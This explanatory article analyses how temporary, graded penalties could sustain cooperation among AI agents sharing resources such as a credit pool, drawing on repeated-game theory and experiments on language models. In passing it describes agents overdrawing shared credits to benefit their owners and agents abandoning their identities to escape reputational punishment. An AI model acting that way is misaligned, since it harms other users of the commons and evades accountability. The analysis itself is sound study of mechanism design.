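# Graded, time-limited sanctions for defection in multi-agent AI systems

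## What is a graded, time-limited sanction?

A graded, time-limited sanction is a temporary penalty for breaking a cooperative arrangement, and its size depends on what the offender did. For example, a sports league might suspend a player for three matches after a first foul and six after a second. Researchers now ask whether such penalties could get AI agents (programs in which a large language model chooses actions over many steps) to keep to a shared arrangement.

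Suppose four companies let their agents draw on one pool of credits for an online data service. The pool refills every midnight, and the companies have agreed that each agent takes a quarter. One agent begins to take a third, because more credits let it finish more work for its owner, and the other three run out before the day is over. The other three companies could shut the offender out for good, shut it out for a day, charge it for the excess, or let their own agents overdraw in return.

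In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the same failure inside a single organisation. Each agent draws freely on a shared daily credit to advance its own task, the credit runs out early, and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little. They expect goodwill to work poorly between organisations, because a company that configures its agents to hold back loses out to companies that do not. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues call such resources "artificial commons" and give open-source codebases, public databases and computing power as examples.

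### The prisoner's dilemma

An example with two agents shows why overdrawing is tempting. Each day, agents A and B each either cooperate by keeping to their half of the pool or defect by taking more. If both cooperate, each finishes 2 jobs. If both defect, the pool runs dry early and each finishes 1. If only one defects, it finishes 3 and the other finishes none.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
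| A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A defects | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma, and Slantchev (2004) works through it with these four numbers in the lecture notes *Game Theory*. Whatever B does, A finishes one more job by defecting (3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects), and the same holds for B. In a single round, both therefore defect and finish 1 job each, although they would finish 2 each if both cooperated.

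Two differences between these payoffs matter for any punishment. The temptation gain, g, is how much more an agent gets in one round by defecting than by cooperating when the other cooperates, here 3 − 2 = 1. The punishment loss, ℓ, is how much less an agent gets in each round of mutual defection than in one of mutual cooperation, here 2 − 1 = 1.

Repetition does not sustain cooperation if both agents know which round is the last. Suppose the pool closes after thirty days. On day thirty, neither agent can be punished later, so both defect. On day twenty-nine, both can foresee that they will defect the next day whatever they do now, so they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier day back to day one. Slantchev shows that every equilibrium of the finite game, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by departing alone, results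 in defection in every round.

Language models differ in how closely they follow this logic. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play ten-round cooperation games and told them the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 56% to 57% of last rounds, when nobody could punish them any more, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but cannot rule out that they fail to apply backward induction. Either way, the unravelling argument applies to agents that maximise their payoffs, and a given model may not be one.

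When no agent knows which round is the last, the argument for defecting cannot start from that round, and any defection might be punished later. Conditional cooperation can then be an equilibrium if the players think the game is likely enough to continue. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports fifteen-round games in which the models did not know the number of rounds, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end. However, the models could also send each other messages, so these results do not prove that fear of punishment produced the cooperation.

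### The discount factor

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a payoff one round later. A payoff of 2 in the next round is worth 2δ now, and the same payoff a round after that is worth 2δ². A payoff of 2 in every round forever, starting now, is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which sums to 2/(1 − δ).

The number δ combines patience with the chance that the interaction continues. If an agent values next-round payoffs at 95% of present ones and the interaction has a 90% chance of lasting another round, δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Experimenters can set the chance of continuing directly. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), the prompt gives a language model the chance of another round as 0, 0.5 or 0.75, so sessions last one, two or four rounds on average. The paper compares these with sessions of exactly one, two or four rounds, announced in advance, so that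 the average length is the same and the only difference is whether the model knows when the session will end.

For software agents, the chance that the game continues depends on how people build and deploy them. The same agents must meet again, which cannot happen if an owner starts an agent for one purchase and then deletes it. The agents also need memory, because an agent that neither keeps nor receives a record of who overdrew yesterday cannot respond to it today, and each day becomes a separate single-round game.

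Identity is the harder condition, because the offender may be able to change it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that earns business through its reputation and can at any time cheat, abandon its name and start again. An agent that cheats loses the future business attached to the old name, plus whatever it must spend to re-establish itself. When both losses are small, reputation stops deterring cheating. Even a perfectly patient agent may then cheat, because the punishment falls on a name it no longer uses. Gatta and colleagues point to blockchain markets, where a new address often costs little to create. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

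### Grim trigger and its threshold

The simplest threat of future punishment is grim trigger, in which an agent cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. It deters defection if an agent would earn more over time by continuing to cooperate than by defecting and facing that punishment.

An agent that keeps cooperating receives 2 in every round:

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

An agent that defects now receives 3 once and 1 in every round after that:

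3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, and so

δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting 12, so the agent cooperates. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 2.9 and defecting about 3.4, so it defects. Delaying defection doesn't change either result, because the agent faces the same comparison every round.

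For other payoffs the threshold is g/(g + ℓ). *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) gives the same condition in terms of the four payoffs. Cooperation requires more patience when the temptation is larger and less when the punishment is harsher. If defecting alone paid 5 instead of 3, g would be 3 and the threshold would be 3/4.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a rough check on whether models respond at all to how long a game is likely to last. Across its tournaments, the chance that the game would end after any round rose from 10% to 25% and, in a stress test, to 75%. For an agent that cares about later payoffs as much as present ones, δ is then 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, and only the last is below the threshold for the payoffs above. Google's Gemini switched to unconditional defection at 75%, as the theory predicts. OpenAI's model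 became more forgiving when the chance rose from 10% to 25%, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The calculation so far assumes that the other agent will punish. A threat deters only if it is credible, meaning that carrying it out would be in the punisher's own interest once the defection has happened. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that meets this condition after every possible history, including those that would not occur if the agents followed their strategies. Grim trigger meets it when δ ≥ 1/2. Once both agents expect permanent defection, an agent that defects gets 1, while an agent that cooperates gets 0 and does not persuade the other agent to cooperate.

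Small changes to the rule can break it. Slantchev considers a naive version in which each agent punishes only the other's defections and ignores its own. An agent that has just defected would then have to cooperate while the other punishes it, earning 0 in that round when defecting would earn 1, so it will not follow the rule. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's last move, is subgame-perfect only when δ is exactly 1/2. Above that, an agent that has just been exploited does better to cooperate than to retaliate, because retaliating makes the two agents take turns exploiting each other forever.

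A credible threat makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two agents that expect each other to defect forever are in equilibrium at any δ, however patient they are. Results known as folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of payoffs that leaves each better off than the worst the others could force on it. A designer can therefore use the theory to work out which punishments would suffice, but not to predict which of them a group of agents will settle on.

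### Why permanence is costly

Grim trigger does no harm as long as nobody errs, because no agent has to carry out the threat. But suppose a logging fault records one agent's Monday credits under Tuesday. The others see an overdraw and defect, which ends cooperation permanently even though nobody tried to gain anything. Li and colleagues make the same point about natural resources, where a poor season can look like overharvesting. The punishers also lose: with the payoffs above, each gets 1 instead of 2 in every round from then on. And an agent already under permanent punishment has nothing more to lose by behaving badly.

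Ending a punishment after a set time limits the damage of a mistake. Two traditions lie behind the idea. Repeated-game theory has a standard form of it called limited retaliation, in which agents defect for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate again. Slantchev shows that this too can sustain cooperation if the agents are patient enough. The other tradition is the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's study of commons. She compared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations with others that had failed. In her chapter of the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she lists graduated sanctions among eight design principles of the lasting systems. Game theorists look for a punishment large enough to outweigh the gain from defecting, but the first penalty in many of Ostrom's cases was far too small for that.

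### Duration, proportion and escalation

A sanction is graded if its size depends on the gravity of the offence (proportion), the number of earlier offences (escalation), or both. Its duration is whether and when it ends, either after a fixed number of rounds or once the offender has met a stated condition. A designer can choose proportion, escalation and duration independently, although everyday talk of a "graduated" or "proportionate" response often implies that the response is also temporary. Ostrom's term "graduated" covers penalties that vary with the "seriousness and context of the offense".

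| Rule for the credit pool | Does it end? | Proportionate? | Escalating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exclusion for any overdraw | No | No | No |
| One day's suspension for any overdraw | Yes | No | No |
| One day's suspension per 100 credits overdrawn | Yes | Yes | No |
| A day for the first overdraw, a week for the second, a month for later ones | Yes | No | Yes |
| A warning, then a week, then permanent exclusion | Not at the last step | No | Yes |

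The last rule is a common design, but its harshest penalty is permanent, as in grim trigger. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* lists "proportional" and "reversible" as two of the qualities that institutions can give a sanction. A penalty can be proportional without being reversible, as permanent exclusion may be for a very grave offence.

### Retaliation and enforcement

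In both grim trigger and limited retaliation, the other agents punish a defector by ceasing to cooperate, the only punishment available in the game, and some of the harm falls on them. For example, if one of four agents sharing a pool of credits overdraws and the other three overdraw in response, those three also take credits from one another.

An enforcer is a party or program outside the game that monitors the agents and applies sanctions. Reid and colleagues sketch an online marketplace that detects matching price rises among sellers' agents and automatically suspends those agents from trading. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes using such external, explicit constraints to govern groups of language model agents in general. In mixed arrangements, the agents make the rules and software applies them. For example, in the simulated fishery of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice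 Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents propose rules as computer code and vote on them, and the rules they pass can penalise an excessive catch or remove an agent from the group.

If an enforcer reliably takes more than 1 from a defector within the same round, cooperation is the better choice regardless of δ, even in a game played only once. This applies to a fine the enforcer can collect immediately. A suspension takes away future rounds, so its effect still depends on how much the agent values those rounds and whether it can return under another name.

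## How long must a punishment last to deter defection?

A temporary punishment deters an agent if the cooperation it would lose is worth more to it than the gain from defecting. Under limited retaliation, as Slantchev defines it, if either agent defects, both defect for the next k rounds and then cooperate again, whatever either did during those rounds. With the credit pool and k = 2, if one agent overdraws on Monday, both overdraw on Tuesday and Wednesday and go back to taking half on Thursday.

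### The condition for limited retaliation

Suppose an agent considers defecting while the other follows the rule. It gains g at once. In each of the next k rounds it gets the payoff of mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation, and so loses ℓ. The loss one round ahead is worth ℓδ now, the next ℓδ², and the last ℓδ^k. After that the agent earns the same as if it had never defected, so later rounds drop out of the comparison. Defecting does not pay when

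g ≤ ℓ(δ + δ² + … + δ^k).

To shorten the sum, call it S. Multiplying S by δ moves every term along by one, so S − δS leaves only δ − δ^(k+1). Dividing by 1 − δ gives S = δ(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes

g ≤ ℓδ(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ).

As k grows, δ^k shrinks towards zero and the condition approaches g ≤ ℓδ/(1 − δ), which rearranges to the grim trigger condition, δ ≥ g/(g + ℓ).

It is enough to check that a single defection is unprofitable, because an agent that defects again each time cooperation resumes only repeats the same loss every k + 1 rounds. The calculation assumes that the punishment starts in the next round. Any delay in noticing the defection shrinks every term of the sum.

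In the credit pool, g and ℓ are both 1. The table gives the lowest δ at which each punishment length deters defection, and each agent's loss from the punishment, measured in jobs, if δ is 0.9.

| Punishment length k | Lowest sufficient δ | Cost to each agent at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.519 | 3.10 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 3.69 |
| Permanent | 0.5 | 9.00 |

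One round of punishment is never enough here, because the agent gains 1 today and loses 1 tomorrow, and it always gives tomorrow's loss less weight. With a second round, any agent with δ of at least 0.618 cooperates. A third round achieves more than 60% of the remaining reduction in this threshold, and all rounds after the fifth together lower it by less than 0.01. Extending the punishment from five rounds to a permanent one therefore deters only those additional agents whose δ is just above 0.5.

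Extra rounds of punishment increase the loss when a punishment starts by mistake. At δ = 0.9, each agent loses 1.71 jobs if the punishment lasts two rounds and 9 if it is permanent defection, although either punishment is more than enough to outweigh a gain of 1.

How many rounds count as "the first few" depends on the temptation. When g is 3, grim trigger's threshold is 0.75. A four-round punishment would then deter only agents with δ of at least 0.89, and it would take ten rounds to lower that requirement to about 0.76.

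### Why the agents would carry it out

As with grim trigger, an agent that cooperates while the other punishes does worse in that round, because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round. It gains nothing later either, because the punishment lasts k rounds whatever either agent does. Slantchev concludes that limited retaliation is subgame-perfect if k is at least 2 and the agents are patient enough. Under tit-for-tat, by contrast, the length of the punishment depends on what the offender does during it.

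This argument covers only punishments in which everyone defects. If punishers must act against their immediate interest, they need enough patience to continue until the punishment ends, which is harder when it lasts longer. In an example from communication networks, *Repeated Games With Intervention* (2011) finds that beyond a certain length, longer punishments of this kind require a higher δ.

### The shortest sufficient length

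A designer who has some idea of the agents' patience can turn the condition around and solve for k. Dividing by ℓδ/(1 − δ) and rearranging gives δ^k ≤ 1 − g(1 − δ)/(ℓδ). Taking logarithms and dividing by ln δ, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

k ≥ ln(1 − g(1 − δ)/(ℓδ)) / ln δ.

For the credit pool with δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is ln(0.889)/ln(0.9), or about 1.12, so k = 2. With δ = 0.6, it is ln(0.333)/ln(0.6), or about 2.15, so k = 3. A designer who knows only that δ is between 0.6 and 0.9 should choose three rounds.

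Rounding a punishment up to a whole number of rounds sacrifices more cooperation than deterrence requires, but agents can avoid this by randomizing the length. At δ = 0.9, an offender loses 0.9 from one round of punishment, just short of the gain of 1 from defecting. If the agents add a second round with a probability of one in eight, using a random draw that both can see, the expected loss rises to just over 1. *The effect of punishment duration of trigger strategies and quasifinite continuation probabilities* (1999) uses strategies coordinated by such public signals to determine, for every possible duration of punishment, when a cooperative equilibrium exists.

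An experiment or marketplace that uses temporary punishments needs a margin above grim trigger's threshold. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) sets the chance that its games continue above calculated thresholds. For the prisoner's dilemma, it calculates the threshold for permanent punishment because that is simpler, but the benchmark strategy in its code punishes for a limited time. The two thresholds can be far apart. With the credit pool's payoffs, δ = 0.55 would be comfortably high enough for grim trigger but too low for a two-round punishment.

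### When no length is enough

When δ is below g/(g + ℓ), the expression inside the logarithm is negative and the formula has no solution. Even permanent punishment fails to deter defection, because the agent values all future rounds of cooperation together at less than g, and a shorter punishment takes away less. At δ = 0.4, an agent in the credit pool values all future cooperation at only 0.67 jobs, while defecting gains it 1 job. The designer has to reduce the temptation, increase the loss per round, or make the agents more likely to meet again.

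Even a very patient agent is deterred only if the punishment lasts long enough. However close δ is to 1, each of the k discounted terms is less than 1, so their sum is less than k. The punishment can therefore outweigh the gain only if kℓ is greater than g, or k is greater than g/ℓ. In the pool, this means that a single round is too short to deter any agent. If g were 3, the punishment would have to last at least four rounds.

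The length of a punishment also doesn't matter if the defection destroys what the punishment would withhold. In a game analyzed by Seven (2026) in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, two players share a resource that either can liquidate, which ends the game. A player who liquidates alone gets far more than from one round of sustainable use, and can't be punished afterwards. Seven proves that, under certain conditions on how the resource grows, both players liquidate in the first round, even if the game has no fixed end and however patient they are. The agents in the credit pool would face a similar problem if a large enough overdraw led the data service to close the account.

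### Agents that differ, and a known last round

The formula applies to each agent separately. A single k for all agents must be long enough to deter the one that is hardest to deter, usually the one with the least patience or the greatest temptation to defect. Alternatively, the length can depend on which agent defected.

Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026), in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, take the second course and add a complication, a last round that both players know in advance. Their players answer the first defection of the game with a limited punishment and any later one with defection until the end. The length of the limited punishment has to meet two requirements:

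- **The offender must not profit.** From the defection to the end of the punishment, the offender must earn no more than it would have earned by cooperating. This sets a minimum length, and it is the same formula as above with the offender's own g and δ.
- **The victim must be willing to resume.** When the punishment ends, the victim must do at least as well by cooperating for the rest of the game as by defecting immediately. A defection at that point would bring mutual defection until the end, so enough rounds must remain for this to hurt. That sets a maximum length, which depends on the victim's g and δ and on how much of the game is left.

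In their worked examples, the game lasts 20 rounds. Mutual cooperation pays 10 and mutual defection pays 3, so ℓ is 7. If g is 5 for both players, one round of punishment deters a patient player with a δ of 0.9, while an impatient player with a δ of 0.45 needs three. A single round can work here, unlike in the credit pool, because ℓ is larger than g. If the patient player defects in round 1, any punishment from 1 to 15 rounds satisfies both requirements. The maximum falls by one with each round that passes.

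By round 15, only one punishment length still works for each player. If the impatient player defects in that round, the punishment fills rounds 16 to 18 and cooperation resumes in round 19. The patient victim then has one more round at stake, which is just enough to keep it cooperating. If the impatient player defects in round 16, the three rounds of punishment needed to deter it last through round 19. Cooperation could resume only in round 20, when the victim would rather defect because it has nothing further to lose. From round 16 on, no length satisfies both requirements, so after a defection the players defect until the end.

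The last round in which a temporary punishment can work is the same whichever player defects. The remaining rounds must include the offender's minimum punishment, the round in which cooperation resumes, and the rounds needed to keep the victim cooperating. Swapping the players' roles changes the order of these parts but not their total length. The table gives four of the cases from Parilina and colleagues.

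| Player 1 | Player 2 | Shortest punishment for player 1 | Shortest punishment for player 2 | Last round in which it can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 5, δ = 0.9 | g = 5, δ = 0.45 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| g = 6, δ = 0.8 | g = 1, δ = 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| g = 6, δ = 0.47 | g = 1, δ = 0.99 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| g = 6, δ = 0.9 | g = 1, δ = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

The last two rows show that impatience and strong temptation matter more together than either does alone. Deterring a player with both traits takes a five-round punishment, because its δ of 0.47 is barely above its grim-trigger threshold of 0.46. When one player is strongly tempted but patient and the other is impatient but has little to gain from defecting, one round is enough for each, even though the impatient player's δ is only 0.2.

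Parilina and colleagues also find that raising the payoff of mutual cooperation widens the range of workable lengths more than lowering the temptation payoff by a similar amount. This is because a higher cooperative payoff both reduces g and increases ℓ.

This assumes that everyone knows everyone's payoffs and patience. Otherwise, an agent would have a reason to appear patient, since patient offenders get shorter punishments. A designer who cannot measure δ would probably have to apply the longest of the minimum lengths to everybody, and would then lose the ability to use punishment a few rounds earlier.

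### Approximate equilibrium

Under these strategies, both players still cooperate in the last round, when defecting is profitable and nobody can respond. The strategies are therefore not an exact equilibrium, and backward induction shows that no exact equilibrium in this game includes cooperation. Parilina and colleagues use a weaker standard, the ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by departing from its strategy. They prove that their strategies meet this standard after every history of play, with ε at least as large as the gain from defecting in the last round.

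For a player with a δ of 0.9, a last-round gain of 5 is worth 0.675 when discounted to the start of the 20-round game. In the last round itself it is worth the full 5, half the payoff from a round of cooperation. A player that recalculates during the game will eventually face the larger figure. The result therefore shows that cooperation can last if the players are willing to pass up a gain of that size, but gives them no reason to do so. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to ε-equilibria in general in *Refundable Deposits*, arguing that the player gives up a payoff of ε and never recovers it.

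Seven also obtains cooperation in games with a known end, but by restricting what a player can do. Each player chooses a single probability of following grim trigger and must apply it in every round, so it cannot cooperate for most of the game and defect only at the end. Any chance of defecting in the last round applies equally to earlier rounds, when much of the game is left for punishment. Without discounting, full cooperation is then an equilibrium if (H − 1)ℓ ≥ 2g, where H is the number of rounds. For the credit pool, three rounds are enough. The restriction might suit a simple program that does not track the round number, but not a model such as Gemini 3 Pro, which stopped cooperating altogether in the last round of Affonso's games.

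### Refundable deposits

Salizzoni and colleagues leave players free to defect in the last round, but a player that does so can lose its deposits. After each round, every player may pay a set deposit to a neutral intermediary. The intermediary returns the deposits when the game ends, except to the first player that defected or failed to pay. Once a player does either, the players defect for the rest of the game.

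Suppose the credit pool runs for exactly three days, δ is 0.9, and each agent deposits the value of 0.6 jobs after each of the first two days. For each day, the table compares an agent's expected payoff from that day onwards if it cooperates to the end with its expected payoff if it defects that day, assuming the other agent follows the rule.

| Day | Cooperating, without deposits | Cooperating, with deposits | Defecting |
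|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.42 | 5.25 | 4.71 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 4.28 | 3.90 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.00 |

The deposits make cooperating the better choice on every day. Without them, the agent would defect on day three, and on day two as well even if it expected cooperation on day three. The agent gets its 1.2 jobs back in full, but the intermediary pays no interest, so the wait costs the agent about 0.17 jobs in present value. Salizzoni and colleagues show that the discounted cost of small regular deposits stays bounded however long the game lasts, while the total at stake keeps growing. They also show that collecting the deposits late is cheaper.

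Their results for the prisoner's dilemma closely fit the formula for k. At the start no deposit is at stake, so the prospect of losing future cooperation has to deter defection by itself. This takes at least as many later rounds as the shortest sufficient punishment. For the credit pool at δ = 0.9, that means two later rounds, so the game must last at least three. The deposits are needed only near the end, when too few rounds remain, and the amount at stake in the last round must be at least g. For most of the payoffs and discount factors they take from earlier studies, a game of two or three rounds is long enough. Below grim trigger's threshold, the deposits do not help however long the game is, because an agent that cares so little about the future would not pay them.

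Although each player's financial loss is limited to its deposits, the mutual defection that follows a breach is as unforgiving as grim trigger. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that this is wasteful in larger groups. In a game where eight players contribute to a common fund, they consider a milder response in which some players keep cooperating after another defects, with further deposits to enforce this.

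Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2025), in *An efficient payment scheme for sustaining cooperation in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, propose a related remedy that works with limited retaliation. Before play begins, the players agree to pool their earnings from cooperation and receive them on a schedule that holds some back. At every point, the payments a player is still owed must be worth at least as much as defecting. The scheme pays out more in earlier rounds than a previous version, which paid most of the money in the last round.

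Deposits move the problem of commitment from the players to the intermediary, which must observe every action and payment, keep the money safe, and follow a refund rule fixed in advance. It never owes a player more than that player paid in, so it needs no funds of its own. However, Salizzoni and colleagues allow it to keep what a defector forfeits, in which case it earns money whenever it declares that a player has defected.

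## How severe should a sanction be, and should it rise with repetition?

Until now the loss per round of punishment, ℓ, has been whatever mutual defection costs. An enforcer can choose a different loss, s, by setting a fine or cutting an agent's allowance. The condition for deterrence keeps its form, with s in place of ℓ:

g ≤ s(δ + δ² + … + δ^k).

A heavier punishment can therefore be shorter. For δ = 0.9, the table shows how many rounds of mutual defection (at ℓ = 1) deter offences of different sizes, and the loss that would deter each offence in a single round.

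| Gain from the offence | Rounds of mutual defection | Or a loss in one round of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.44 |
| 8 | 21 | 8.89 |
| 10 | no length is enough | 11.11 |

The single-round loss needed to deter a gain of g is g/δ, so it doubles when the gain doubles. The length of mutual defection needed grows faster, because each extra round is further away and counts for less. An agent loses only 9 jobs in present value if mutual defection lasts forever, so no length deters a gain of 10. Severity can also help deter impatient agents. At δ = 0.4, even permanent mutual defection fails to deter defection in the credit pool, but a loss of 2.5 jobs in the next round would be enough.

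A fine also spares the other agents, who lose as much as the offender in every round of mutual defection. But the enforcer has to be able to collect it. An agent suspended from the pool for one day loses only the 2 jobs it would have finished that day, so to impose a loss of 4.44, the enforcer has to draw on something else, such as a deposit.

Extra severity can also bring diminishing returns. *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kangas, 2023) models a population in which some players follow tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. In its numerical example, tit-for-tat scores higher than defecting only if at least a third of the population follows it. A penalty of half the temptation payoff lowers that share to a fifth, and a penalty of the whole payoff lowers it to a seventh. The share never reaches zero, because the penalty applies only when a player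 exploits a cooperator, which cannot happen if everyone defects.

### Short, harsh punishments

Without an enforcer, agents that want to impose a loss greater than ℓ usually have to hurt themselves too, so the threat may not be credible. Dilip Abreu's *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988) shows how to make it credible with an optimal penal code, which assigns each player the worst punishment that is still an equilibrium. If a player resists its punishment, the punishment restarts, so resisting only postpones the return to cooperation.

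Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) works out the best punishment for a cartel of identical firms, among punishments that treat all firms alike. Every firm does badly for one period (the "stick"), and then the firms cooperate (the "carrot"). According to the passages quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), the carrot is the most profitable cooperation that this same punishment can sustain.

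Suppose either agent can take a third action, jamming the credit pool for a day by flooding it with requests. Nobody finishes any jobs that day, and an agent that jams the pool also loses 1 job. The agents agree that after any defection both will jam the pool for one day and then cooperate again, and that if either fails to jam it, both must jam it the next day.

Grim trigger fails at δ = 0.4, but a single day of jamming can sustain cooperation. Jamming leaves each agent with −1 instead of 2, and this loss of 3 is worth 1.2 on the day before, which outweighs the gain of 1 from defecting. On the punishment day, an agent that jams gets −1 now and cooperation afterwards, worth 0.33 in total. An agent that refuses gets 0 now but faces the same punishment tomorrow, which is worth 0.4 × 0.33, or 0.13. Both agents therefore jam. With this punishment, any δ of at least 1/3 sustains cooperation, compared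 with 1/2 for grim trigger.

Length and severity are interchangeable here too. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels* compares a one-day punishment with a price war of several days, in which firms produce so much that the price falls to zero. With the best choice of output, both sustain cooperation under the same condition. In both, the firms' losses during the punishment cancel out all their later profits from the cartel, and a longer war spreads those losses over more days.

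Such punishments need an action that hurts more than defection does. In the original pool, an agent can always secure 1 job a day by defecting, so permanent mutual defection is the harshest punishment possible. Jamming allows a harsher one, but only by giving the agents a means of sabotage, and each of them would then lose 3 jobs after a mistaken accusation. If agents can pay one another, a fine may replace sabotage. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) show that optimal punishments keep the stick-and-carrot structure when players can transfer money, even if they observe one another's actions imperfectly.

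### The case for proportion

Under Abreu's penal codes, a given player faces the same punishment after any deviation, and Abreu writes that there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". A punishment that deters the most tempting offence also deters the less tempting ones, so it never has to be carried out.

That argument fails once some agents offend anyway. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), Stigler observes that a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. Marginal deterrence is his term for the missing incentive to steal less. To provide it, each increase in the size of an offence should add at least as much to the expected penalty as to the gain.

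If any overdraw from the credit pool led to a one-day suspension, an agent that overdrew would lose 1.8 jobs at δ = 0.9. That would deter an overdraw worth 1 extra job but not one worth 2. Because the suspension would be the same for any overdraw, an agent that overdrew would have no reason to stop at 2 extra jobs if it could get 5.

A suspension of one day per extra job only partly solves this, because discounting makes each further day a smaller punishment. The agent loses the equivalent of 1.8 jobs on the first day, 1.06 on the sixth and 0.96 on the seventh. From the seventh extra job on, each one therefore adds more to the gain than to the punishment. An agent that starts from zero still does better not to overdraw by 7, because it would lose 9.4 jobs over the seven days. But an agent that is going to overdraw by 6 anyway might as well continue. To preserve marginal deterrence, the designer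 has to lengthen the suspension more than proportionately or switch to a fine.

A proportionate scheme can also ignore small offences. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, study a setting in which the authorities monitor all levels of an activity equally but can punish them differently. They find that, for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. A designer who tolerates small overdraws has to expect agents to make them. If four agents share 1,200 credits a day and the operator ignores overdraws of up to 10 each, agents that maximise their payoffs will each take 310, and the pool will be 40 credits short. Setting the official share at 290 would prevent the shortfall.

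### Scaling later obligations to past shortfalls

In a repeated game, agents can build proportion into the terms of cooperation itself. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, propose a strategy called Linear Compensation for countries that have agreed how much each will cut its emissions. If a country falls short, its obligation for the next period is

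new obligation = target + α × (own shortfall − average shortfall),

where α is a fixed factor. The other countries' obligations fall by the same total amount. If everybody then meets the new obligations, all return to their targets in the period after that.

The same rule could work with credits. Four agents share 1,200 credits a day, 300 each, and one takes 400. Its excess is 100 and the average excess is 25. With α = 1.6, its allowance the next day is 300 − 1.6 × 75 = 180, and the others may take 340 each, so the total is still 1,200. The offender gained 100 credits and loses 120, worth 108 when discounted at δ = 0.9. With α below about 1.48, it would still profit. An agent that overdrew by 10 credits would lose only 12.

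An advantage of Linear Compensation is that the agents have no reason to cancel the punishment. Under grim trigger or limited retaliation, everyone does worse while the punishment lasts, so the offender can propose dropping it and the victims would gain by agreeing. An offender who foresees this is less likely to be deterred. Linear Compensation keeps total contributions at the optimal level and only changes who makes them, so the compliant players gain from the punishment and would lose by waiving it. Heitzig and colleagues contrast this with the Kyoto Protocol, which added 1.3 times a country's shortfall to its next obligation without reducing any other country's. Total cuts would then exceed the optimal amount, so all the countries would have a reason to renegotiate. A country that never met its obligations would also face no consequence.

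Heitzig and colleagues prove that no player or group of players gains by departing from their strategy, if α is large enough. They also show that random errors do not build up. But they assume that everyone can see each contribution, that an extra unit costs every player the same (as it would with a market in emission permits), and that obligations can grow without limit.

The last assumption matters for the credit pool. If the offender keeps taking 400 a day, its allowance falls from 180 to 36 and then below zero by the fourth day. It then owes credits to the pool, but an agent that ignored its allowance may also ignore its debt. The others can respond only by taking more than their original shares, until the pool is empty. Heitzig and colleagues note that when obligations have a limit, whether the strategy deters large shortfalls depends on the payoffs and on δ.

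### When a fine becomes a price

A proportionate sanction for a minor offence is small, and small sanctions can backfire. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

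Before the fine, those six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week each. The average was about 16 over the twelve weeks of the fine and almost 19 in the four weeks after the centres abolished it. In the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

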